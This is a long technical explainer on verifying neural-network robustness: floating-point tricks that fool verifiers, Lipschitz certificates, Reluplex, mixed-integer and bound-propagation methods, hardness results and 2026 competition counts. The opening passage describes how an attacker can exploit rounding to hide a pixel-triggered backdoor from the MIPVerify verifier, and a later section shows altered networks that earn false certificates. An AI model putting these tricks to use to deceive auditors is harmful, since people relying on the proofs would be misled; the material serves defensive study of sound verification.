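Zombori and colleagues designed a network to fool MIPVerify, with one unit that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which puts some inputs in the other class. MIPVerify relies on an optimisation program that may add the numbers in a different order and get 0, which hides those inputs. It missed the violations with all three optimisation programs and every setting they tried. They showed that an attacker could use this trick to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, triggered by a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05.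 The huge weights would look suspicious, so they also spread them over 20 or 50 layers. A very small random change to the weights defeats this particular attack.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem if the network itself runs in floating point. Suppose someone adds this term to y1 in the small network:

1 − ((2²⁵ + 1) − 2²⁵).

In exact arithmetic, the term is 0, so every proof about the original network still applies. A float32 program that evaluates the term in the bracketed order rounds 2²⁵ + 1 to 2²⁵ and gets 1 for the whole term. y1 is then at least 1, and every input in the box violates the property.

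### False Lipschitz certificates

A conservative method might leave enough slack to absorb rounding errors in practice. Murray (2026) tested this for Lipschitz certificates in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. These certificates use a constant L that limits how fast the margin can change, and certify an input if its margin is greater than L·ε. On the small network, the margin at (0, 0) is 1 and L is 2, so the certificate covers every ε below 0.5. On larger networks, L is usually an overestimate, so the certificate is more conservative than necessary.

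Murray tested a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. The three networks classified handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, with standard ε values of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 respectively, measured in Euclidean distance. Murray checked every pair of inputs in exact arithmetic.

| Inputs searched | Networks | False certificates found |
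|---|---|---|
| any float32 input, starting near a class boundary | ordinary | 30 per network, at ε from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| test images with whole-number pixels, at the standard ε | ordinary | none |
| test images with whole-number pixels, at the standard ε | altered by an attacker | 24, 204 and 370 |

The 30 in the first row is where Murray stopped searching. These false certificates prove that caution alone doesn't make the method sound, but the values of ε are far too small to matter in practice.

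For the last row, Murray added a large constant (a million on the digit network) to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. In float32 the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates, or 0.25%. On the other two networks it refuted 2.5% and 7.9%, and a better search might refute more.

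These results suggest that rounding is a small concern for an ordinary float32 network at an ordinary ε. It matters much more when the network's supplier might want to cheat.

### Allowing for rounding in a proof

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying the property at a slightly larger ε does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because an attacker can scale a network's scores to make the effect of rounding as large as they like.

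Murray's method calculates how much room rounding needs. It requires

margin − L·ε > rounding error at the reference input + rounding error anywhere in the perturbation set,

with a proven upper limit for each error. On the small network the reference scores are exact, and rounding elsewhere raises y1 by at most 2⁻²³, or 0.00000012. The certificate therefore holds for the float32 program whenever ε is below 0.49999994, which excludes the tied input.

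The new check rejected every false certificate in the table. It lowered the share of certified digit images only from 95.74% to 95.50%, but it lowered the share of certified photographs from 46.12% to 18.90%. The drop was larger for photographs because the worst-case rounding error grows with the size of the input, and the photographs' size was large compared with their ε. Measuring the network's actual values in float64 before deployment raised the share of certified photographs to 32.95%.

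The certifier's calculations need checking too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in GloRo, the original program for globally robust networks that can decline to answer. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of digit images at ε = 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on a larger share. The survey also warns that a common way of estimating L approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore gives an L that is too small and certificates that overstate robustness.

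Some verifiers already allow for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on a CPU, according to its developers. A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs the network, but Manino and colleagues found current tools for this weak. They ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

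Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the error, so the verifier and the running network compute the same scores.

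## Proving that no violation exists

The four-case table proved that the small network is robust for every ε below 0.5, because its cases cover every point in the box. Verifiers for larger networks must also cover the whole perturbation set, but they are designed to avoid listing every case. They can give a constraint solver an exact description of the network, compute guaranteed bounds on its outputs, or combine both by splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Most of these proofs assume exact real arithmetic, so they may not hold when the network runs with rounding.

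### Exact constraints

Let a1 = x1 + x2 and a2 = x1 − x2 be the sums that the small network's two ReLUs receive. To find a violation at ε = 0.4, a solver needs values that meet all of these conditions:

−0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4  and  −0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4

a1 = x1 + x2  and  a2 = x1 − x2

h1 = ReLU(a1)  and  h2 = ReLU(a2)

h1 + h2 ≥ 1

Only the third line isn't linear, and each ReLU in it is a choice between two linear cases:

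(a ≥ 0 and h = a)  or  (a ≤ 0 and h = 0).

A ReLU is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, accept this "or" directly. But a simple solver may try every combination of cases, up to 2ⁿ for n ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off these choices for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and repairs values that break a limit. Reluplex also allows h to differ from ReLU(a) and repairs those pairs later. Leaving out the bookkeeping, a run on the small network at ε = 0.6 could go as follows.

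| Repair | x1, x2 | a1, h1 | a2, h2 | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | h1 + h2 is below 1 |
| raise h1 to 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | h1 isn't ReLU(a1) |
| raise a1 to 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0 | h2 isn't ReLU(a2) |
| raise h2 to 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | nothing |

The run ends with a violation at (0.6, 0.4), where y1 is 1.2, and it never had to choose a case.

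At ε = 0.4 no violation exists, so the repairs can't succeed. In the experiments by Katz and colleagues, Reluplex split on a ReLU once it had repaired the same pair five times. On the small network, splitting leads to three contradictions:

- If h1 is inactive, h2 must be at least 1, but a2 is at most 0.8.
- If h1 is active and h2 is inactive, h1 must be at least 1, but a1 is at most 0.8.
- If both are active, 2·x1 must be at least 1, but x1 is at most 0.4.

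These cases cover the whole box, so the verdict is UNSAT.

Reluplex also uses the linear equations to tighten the limits on each variable. If the limits show that a ReLU's sum is always positive or always negative, the solver never has to split on it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. When the limits contradict each other, the solver works out which split caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

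The aircraft property about a slow, distant intruder shows how much this helps. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, although each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases. Marabou is Reluplex's successor. NeuralSAT, another current verifier, also learns from contradictions, using methods from solvers for logic puzzles.

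A small perturbation set makes the solver's work easier. Around the reference input (0.3, 0.1) with ε = 0.05, a1 stays between 0.3 and 0.5 and a2 between 0.1 and 0.3, so both ReLUs are always active and the margin is 1 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.3. Global robustness is harder to prove because the inputs range over a large domain and the solver needs two copies of the network. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

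### Mixed-integer constraints

A ReLU can also become a set of linear constraints with one extra variable, z, that must be 0 or 1. Suppose its sum a lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The encoding that Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe is then

a = h − s,  h ≥ 0,  s ≥ 0,

h ≤ u·(1 − z)  and  s ≤ −l·z.

If z = 0, then s must be 0 and h equals a, so the ReLU is active. If z = 1, then h must be 0 and a equals −s, so the ReLU is inactive. A mixed-integer solver can minimise the margin under these constraints. For the small network at ε = 0.4, it finds a minimum of 0.2, which proves the property.

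Such a solver usually starts by letting each z take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a linear program it can solve quickly. The accuracy of this first answer depends on l and u. With limits of −0.8 and 0.8, the relaxed minimum for the small network is −0.2. With the valid but much looser limits of −1,000 and 1,000, it is −999.4, which is too low to be of much use.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and used "a very large positive constant" for these limits. Gurobi solved three of eight test queries quickly and timed out on all those that required splitting. Tighter limits might have helped Gurobi, so the comparison is weak evidence against mixed-integer solving in general. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer solving for smaller networks after computing tight limits for every ReLU.

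The encoding also requires finite limits. These always exist if the precondition bounds every input, but they may not exist if the property covers every real number.

### Intervals

Bound propagation computes limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. The simplest version uses an interval for each value. On the small network at ε = 0.3, the steps are:

1. x1 and x2 lie between −0.3 and 0.3.
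2. a1 and a2 lie between −0.6 and 0.6.
3. h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 0.6.
4. y1 lies between 0 and 1.2.
5. The margin, 1 − y1, lies between −0.2 and 1.

The lower bound on the margin is −0.2, so this attempt is inconclusive. No violation exists, since the true minimum is 0.4. The bound is too low because step 4 adds the largest h1 to the largest h2, and no single input produces both. The largest h1 occurs only at (0.3, 0.3) and the largest h2 only at (0.3, −0.3).

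### Linear relaxation

CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, avoids part of this error by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If the sum a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

α·a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. If a ReLU is always active or always inactive, it is already linear over the whole set and needs no approximation.

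At ε = 0.3, l is −0.6 and u is 0.6, so the upper line is 0.5·a + 0.3. The proof takes four lines:

h1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.3

h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.3

y1 = h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 0.6

margin = 1 − y1 ≥ 0.4 − x1 ≥ 0.1

The smallest possible margin is at least 0.1, so the property holds. The bound improves because x2 cancels out in the third line. The intervals had lost the information that raising x2 raises one ReLU's sum and lowers the other's.

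At ε = 0.4, the same steps give a margin of at least 0.2 − x1. This lower bound can be as low as −0.2, so the relaxation does not prove that no violation exists. The table compares the methods for every ε.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proves the property for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | ε below 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 − 3ε | ε below about 0.33 |
| Exact minimum | 1 − 2ε | ε below 0.5 |

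*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that for deeper networks, the calculation runs backwards from the output. The margin starts as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. To get a lower bound, the program replaces each ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. It then writes each sum a in terms of the layer before and repeats the process until only the inputs remain. This gives one linear function that never exceeds the margin in the box. The program finds the function's minimum by separately setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the lower value.

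This takes about as long as computing a gradient. But the program first needs l and u for every ReLU, so it treats each ReLU's sum as an output and runs the same calculation on the earlier layers.

The method extends well beyond ReLU networks, but other operations need their own lines. For a curved activation such as tanh, the lines can be tangents or chords. Some networks also multiply their own activations. If x and y are both between 0 and 1, their product is at least x + y − 1 and at most x.

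CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of a few shared unknowns. The shared unknowns capture how the values depend on each other, as the linear functions in CROWN do. A common version bounds each undecided ReLU with two parallel lines, which amounts to setting α to the slope of the upper line. On the small network, this gives the same bound of 1 − 3ε.

### Using gradients to tighten a bound

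The lower line is valid for any α from 0 to 1, but some choices give a better bound than others. The slopes don't matter in the small network, because both ReLUs lower the margin and the bound uses only their upper lines. Suppose instead that y1 = h1 − h2. The margin is then 1 − h1 + h2, and at ε = 0.4 it satisfies

margin ≥ 1 − (0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.4) + α·(x1 − x2).

With α = 1, the right-hand side has a minimum of −0.2 at the corner (−0.4, 0.4), so the bound is inconclusive. For any α between 0.5 and 1, its minimum over the box is 0.6 − 0.8·α. The slope with respect to α is −0.8, so lowering α improves the bound. With a step size of 0.5, one gradient step changes α from 1 to 0.6 and raises the bound to 0.12, which proves the property. At α = 0.5, the bound reaches the true minimum, 0.2.

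This method is called α-CROWN. In a large network, each undecided ReLU has its own slope. Ladner and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to adjust the bounds on the hidden layers and the output together.

PGD also follows gradients, but it changes the input, and its results mean something different.

| | PGD | Tightening a bound |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the input | the slopes α |
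| Aim | lower the margin | raise the lower bound |
| What each step gives | the margin at one input | a limit that holds for every input |
| Success | zero or below: a violation | above zero: a proof |
| Effect of stopping too early | may miss a violation | may leave the property undecided |

If the gradient search over α stops before reaching the optimum, the bound is looser than necessary but still true. A verifier can therefore use the same optimisers as an attack without losing soundness. On the changed network, PGD can find a margin of 0.2 at (0.4, 0.4), and the best lower bound is also 0.2, so the smallest margin is exactly 0.2.

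### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. On the original small network at ε = 0.4, the upper line for an undecided ReLU is 0.5·a + 0.4. Splitting first on h1 and then on h2 gives the following bounds.

| Case | h1 | h2 | Margin is at least | Lowest value in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no split | at most 0.5·a1 + 0.4 | at most 0.5·a2 + 0.4 | 0.2 − x1 | −0.2 |
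| h1 inactive | 0 | at most 0.5·a2 + 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.2 |
| h1 active | x1 + x2 | at most 0.5·a2 + 0.4 | 0.6 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 0.2 |
| h1 active, h2 active | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | 1 − 2·x1 | 0.2 |

Only the case where h1 is active needs a further split, and both of its parts then have a positive bound. Those two parts and the case where h1 is inactive cover the whole box, so the property holds. With two ReLUs, this saves only one case compared with the four-case table, but in a large network each early proof can remove an enormous number of combinations.

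The bounds can also help find violations. At ε = 0.6, the bound before any split is −0.2 − x1, which is lowest at x1 = 0.6. Running the network at (0.6, 0) gives a margin of −0.2, so the verifier can stop and return SAT.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* treats Reluplex as an example of the same approach. The paper notes that Reluplex checks whether each case can contain a violation instead of computing a bound on the margin, and that it doesn't appear to give any case priority.

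When h1 is inactive, x1 + x2 can't be positive, but the bounds in the table cover the whole box and ignore this constraint. Suppose the bound in that case were 0.6 − x1 − x2. Its lowest value would be −0.2, at (0.4, 0.4), where h1 is active. We can add β·(x1 + x2) to the bound for any β of zero or more, because the added term is never positive when h1 is inactive and so can't make the bound too high. With β = 1, the bound becomes 0.6 everywhere. β-CROWN builds such terms into bound propagation, and gradient ascent can choose β in the same way as α.

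Another way to tighten the bounds is to add constraints that involve several ReLUs at once. At ε = 0.4, the separate upper lines allow h1 and h2 both to be 0.6 at (0.4, 0), although their true values there are 0.4. But every input in the box satisfies

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 0.4,

which we can check in each row of the four-case table. With this constraint, the margin is at least 0.6 − x1, or 0.2, and the proof needs no splits. Such constraints are called cutting planes. α,β-CROWN generates them automatically, and they are worthwhile if they save more time on splitting than they take to find and use.

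### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also cut the input box into smaller boxes. This brings the limits l and u closer together, so the lines fit better and more ReLUs have only one possible case. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies each input's weight in the current linear bound by the width of its range and cuts the input with the largest result.

For the small network at ε = 0.4, the first bound is 0.2 − x1. The weight of x2 is zero, so the rule cuts x1.

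| Range of x1 | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.20 | cut at 0 |
| −0.4 to 0 | 0.47 | proved |
| 0 to 0.4 | −0.07 | cut at 0.2 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.28 | proved |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.04 | proved |

A simpler rule always cuts the longest side. In the third row x2 has the longer range, so this rule would cut x2 at 0. Both new boxes would then have a bound of exactly 0, which isn't enough, so the verifier would have to continue. The choice of split can matter a lot, although the weight-based rule isn't always better.

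Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as an aircraft controller with five. Splitting each of an image's 3,072 inputs once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

Splitting on ReLUs always finishes because a network has finitely many of them. It ends with cases in which the network is linear, and a linear program can check each case exactly. Input splitting, however, can continue forever if the smallest margin is exactly zero, because the bounds approach zero without becoming positive.

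Splitting also helps with properties that contain "or". For example, if a single input x lies between −1 and 1, the property "x > −0.1 or x < 0.1" is always true, but neither condition holds over the whole range. After a split at 0, the first condition holds throughout the right-hand part and the second throughout the left-hand part. Robustness properties use "and" instead, so the verifier has to prove a positive margin against each rival class separately.

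### Why verification is hard

All the exact methods can take exponential time, which is to be expected because deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete when linear constraints describe the permitted inputs and the violating outputs. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution can be checked quickly and a fast algorithm for the problem would give a fast algorithm for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, and this is the question of whether P equals NP.

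Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in it. The proof used the violating input itself as the certificate to check, without showing that its numbers can always be short enough to write down in a reasonable time. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active ReLUs. Fixing that list reduces the problem to a linear program, and a standard theorem guarantees that if the program has a solution, it has one that isn't too long. Their argument also shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

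The other half of the proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Take the formula

(p or q or r)  and  (not p or not q or r).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so "not p" becomes 1 − p. A clause is true if its three values add up to at least 1, and one ReLU can compute by how much they fall short:

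first clause: ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

second clause: ReLU(1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q) − r) = ReLU(p + q − r − 1)

The network outputs 1 minus the sum of these shortfalls, and we look for an input where the output is at least 1. With p = 1 and q = r = 0, both shortfalls are 0, so the output is 1 and the formula is satisfied. With p = q = 1 and r = 0, the second shortfall is 1 and the output is 0.

This isn't enough, because the inputs can be fractions. If every variable is 0.5, the values in each clause add up to 1.5, and so every formula would appear to be satisfiable. The network therefore needs two more ReLUs for each variable, such as

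ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5).

For x between 0 and 1, this sum is 0.5 only if x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0.5 rules out fractions. Katz and colleagues printed a condition on a similar sum that also accepts x = 0.5. Sälzer and Lange repaired this half of the proof too.

A fast method for finding violations would thus solve 3-SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that random noise in the weights doesn't remove the difficulty either.

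### Logic puzzles as a test for verifiers

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of networks built this way. Edoardo Manino generated random formulas whose answers are known in advance, each with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the example formula would need eight ReLUs.

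Linear relaxation fails on these networks. For x between 0 and 1, the upper lines of the two ReLUs that rule out fractions are 0.5 − 0.5·x and 0.5·x, which always add up to 0.5. The relaxation therefore treats x = 0.5 as if it were 0 or 1. Setting every variable to 0.5 then looks like a solution to any formula, so relaxing each ReLU separately can't prove UNSAT without splitting.

Splitting on one of a variable's two ReLUs removes the problem for that variable. If ReLU(x − 0.5) is active, x must be 1, and if it is inactive, x must be 0. Branch and bound then works like a logic puzzle solver, trying true and false for one variable at a time. 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, and the verifier depends on contradictions to eliminate most of them early.

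### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm must be. Researchers often base more precise lower bounds on running time on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, used the hypothesis to study how verification time depends on the number of inputs, d. With few inputs, many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can't occur. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has at most 5,051 linear pieces, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations. With ten inputs, the limit rises to about 2 × 10¹³. For networks with ℓ layers and n hidden units, checking every piece takes time that grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)·d). Froese and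 colleagues proved that if the hypothesis is true, no method can do essentially better.

OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), whose title describes a running time that grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables, n. The 3 September 2026 version of the paper by Froese and colleagues predates the refutation and relies on the hypothesis. The lower bounds it derives from the hypothesis are therefore unproven, and they no longer rule out a much faster method for networks with few inputs.

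Their other results don't depend on the hypothesis. They proved, for example, that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the network can have any number of layers. They also gave evidence, based on a different assumption, that the exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs.

The refutation doesn't provide a faster verifier either. A verifier would need to turn the network into a 3-SAT formula, which is the reverse of what the reduction does. This is possible in principle because 3-SAT is NP-complete, but the formula has to encode the network's arithmetic and can have far more variables than the network has ReLUs. A 3-SAT algorithm that is faster for a given number of variables could therefore still be slower than branch and bound on the original network.

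## Search, proof and sampling compared

Verification can take exponential time in the worst case, but many practical problems are easier. The 2026 competition shows how often current tools reach a proof and how much a simple search can do. When neither search nor proof settles a property, a tester can still estimate how common violations are by drawing random inputs.

| Method | Best result | What it establishes | Main cost |
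|---|---|---|---|
| Search | a counterexample | the property is false | gradient steps and restarts |
| Proof | "holds" | no permitted input is a violation, usually assuming exact arithmetic | the number of cases the verifier has to bound |
| Random sampling | no failures in n samples | violations are rare among inputs drawn the same way | n runs of the network |
| Randomised smoothing | a radius | a noise-averaged version of the network keeps its class within that radius | many runs for every prediction |

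A reported proof is only as reliable as the verifier, and even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in 2026. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs of their UNSAT verdicts that other programs could check.

### What the competition counts show

The regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of them. SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then two forms of bound propagation that take little compute, settled 46%.

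| | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 1,182 | 1,007 | 85% |
| Properties proved | 1,982 | 544 | 27% |

These totals suggest that a simple search finds most violations and that simple bounds prove few properties. The first conclusion is less certain than the second, because 662 of SuperSimple's 1,007 violations come from the sentence benchmark safeNLP. On the other benchmarks combined, SuperSimple found 345 violations and α,β-CROWN found 520.

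But 95 of the 175 violations that separate the two tools come from six benchmarks on which SuperSimple settled nothing. On two of these, SobolBox found every known violation without using gradients, so they weren't hard to find. SuperSimple probably had trouble running those networks. If we leave out the six benchmarks and safeNLP, SuperSimple found 345 violations to α,β-CROWN's 425, or 81%. More than half of the remaining difference comes from SoundnessBench, whose designers hid violations from PGD.

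The choice of instances also affects the counts. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that basic bound propagation could prove robust. SuperSimple proved none of their 400 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 266. The vision transformer benchmark also leaves out images on which PGD succeeded. The totals therefore don't show how often either method would succeed on unfiltered properties.

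SuperSimple ran on 64 virtual processors without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN ran on a machine of about the same price that had a GPU. A GPU might have let SuperSimple finish more instances in time.

SuperSimple's 14 incorrect results were all on the logic-puzzle benchmark SAT ReLU. It also received credit for 31 proofs there, even though in exact arithmetic its bounds can't prove any of those properties without splitting. For the output that detects fractions, the relaxed lower bound is exactly zero, so a rounding error that makes it slightly positive would look like a proof. This may explain the wrong answers and some of the correct ones.

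On some benchmarks, simple methods are enough. SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 properties of networks that classify malware. On a set of small image classifiers, it settled 147 of 180, while α,β-CROWN settled 152. It makes sense to try PGD and quickly computed bounds first, and use the more compute-intensive verifier only for the properties they leave undecided.

### Search without gradients

SobolBox, the sampling tool that needs no gradients from the network, entered 11 benchmarks and found 355 violations, while α,β-CROWN found 827 on the same benchmarks. Nearly all of the difference comes from safeNLP. On the other ten benchmarks, SobolBox found 152 violations and α,β-CROWN found 165.

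| Benchmark | Inputs | Known violations | SobolBox | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 42 | 38 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 50 | 49 | 34 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 203 | 662 |

For SAT ReLU, SobolBox has a separate mode that rounds its samples to 0 or 1 and then searches only inputs made up of 0s and 1s. PGD moves through fractions, which the property excludes, so most of its steps can land on inputs that couldn't be counterexamples. On safeNLP, PGD benefits from having 30 slopes in each gradient. The 20-second time limit probably also hurt SobolBox, which often ran for more than a minute on aircraft properties without violations.

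SobolBox also got credit for 204 UNSAT answers that no other tool refuted, although none of them is a proof. On a benchmark of image generators, it got credit for nine UNSAT answers, one more than any verifier proved. It also gave two wrong answers, and the penalties outweighed all the points it had earned on that benchmark. A tester should therefore consider how each tool reaches an UNSAT verdict when reading a competition's UNSAT counts.

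### Which networks and properties each method can handle

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict whether a proof will succeed. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the traffic sign networks, which have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found violations of 36 of those properties.

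The operations in a network and the width of the perturbation set can affect the difficulty of verification more than the network's size does. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only a few pixels change, so most ReLUs are fixed as either active or inactive. Transformers multiply activations together and use softmax, which makes their bounds looser. The traffic sign networks use a sign function, which jumps from −1 to +1 and is hard to enclose between straight lines.

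For small networks, a proof can take no longer than a search. On the aircraft networks, α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds to prove that a property held and less than half a second to find a violation.

A verifier needs a bounding rule for every operation in the network. PGD needs only a gradient, or a usable substitute for one, and random sampling needs only the outputs. In the 2021 study of DNNF, attacks could test several networks that none of the verifiers could run on, but the gap has narrowed since. In the 2026 benchmark comparing pairs of aircraft networks, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and found violations of the other four. Only three other tools settled any of the properties.

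### From "not broken" to "proved"

Attack accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, is an upper limit on the share that are robust. Certified accuracy, the share that a verifier proves robust, is a lower limit if the verifier is sound.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measured both for networks with the same architecture but different training. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ε = 2/255. Certified training uses bounds to make a network easier to prove robust. IBP and MTL-IBP are two versions of it, and MTL-IBP also trains on images that PGD has altered.

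| Training | Accuracy | Not broken | Proved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 points |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 points |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 points |

The PGD-trained network is the most accurate and the hardest to break, but a tester can prove almost nothing about it. It may be robust on 72% of the images. The zero reflects what the verifier could do within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

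That zero also comes from only ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust. If we treat them as a random sample, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the verifier could prove fewer than 26% of images robust. If the share were 26%, the gap would still be 46 points.

At ε = 8/255, PGD training no longer gives better accuracy under attack. The PGD-trained network still classified 35.93% of images correctly under attack, compared with 36.02% for the MTL-IBP network. The verifier proved the MTL-IBP network robust on 35.41% of all images. However, that network is less accurate on unperturbed images, at 54.28% compared with 78.71% for the PGD-trained network.

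Certified training narrows the gap, but proofs can still take a lot of compute. Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, about 5%, timed out. Every other task ended in a proof or a violation, counting misclassified images as violations. The proved and timed-out shares therefore add up to the share for which α,β-CROWN found no violation.

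| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out | Not broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
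| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first two rows, the wide network looks more robust than the standard network by attack accuracy but less robust by certified accuracy. The true share of robust images could be between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard one, so these results can't show which is more robust. At 8/255 few tasks timed out, so attack accuracy and certified accuracy nearly agree.

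Kaulen selected 60 of these properties for the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN proved 27 and found 11 violations, leaving 22 undecided. SuperSimple, a plain PGD search, proved none but also found 11 violations, and no tool found more. On these networks, α,β-CROWN's extra computation produced proofs but no additional violations.

How much splitting improves on bound propagation depends on the network. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained a published MTL-IBP network for ε = 2/255. Bound propagation without splitting proved 50.09% of the images robust, and 68.76% were still classified correctly under attack. The original network had a reported certified accuracy of 63.24% with a complete verifier. Although that figure comes from a different training run,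 the results suggest that splitting can close roughly two thirds of the gap between bound propagation alone and attacks.

The last few proofs take the most time. For Kaulen and colleagues' own MTL-IBP networks at this ε, complete verification took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. The shorter limit didn't change which networks offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue for judging certified training by what verification can prove with little computation. This makes sense for comparing training methods, but somebody who needs a proof of one particular property may still want the longer limit.

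### Bounding the violating fraction

Random sampling gives a guarantee of a different kind. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently and uniformly from the perturbation set, and all of them satisfy the property. If a fraction p of the set were violations, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

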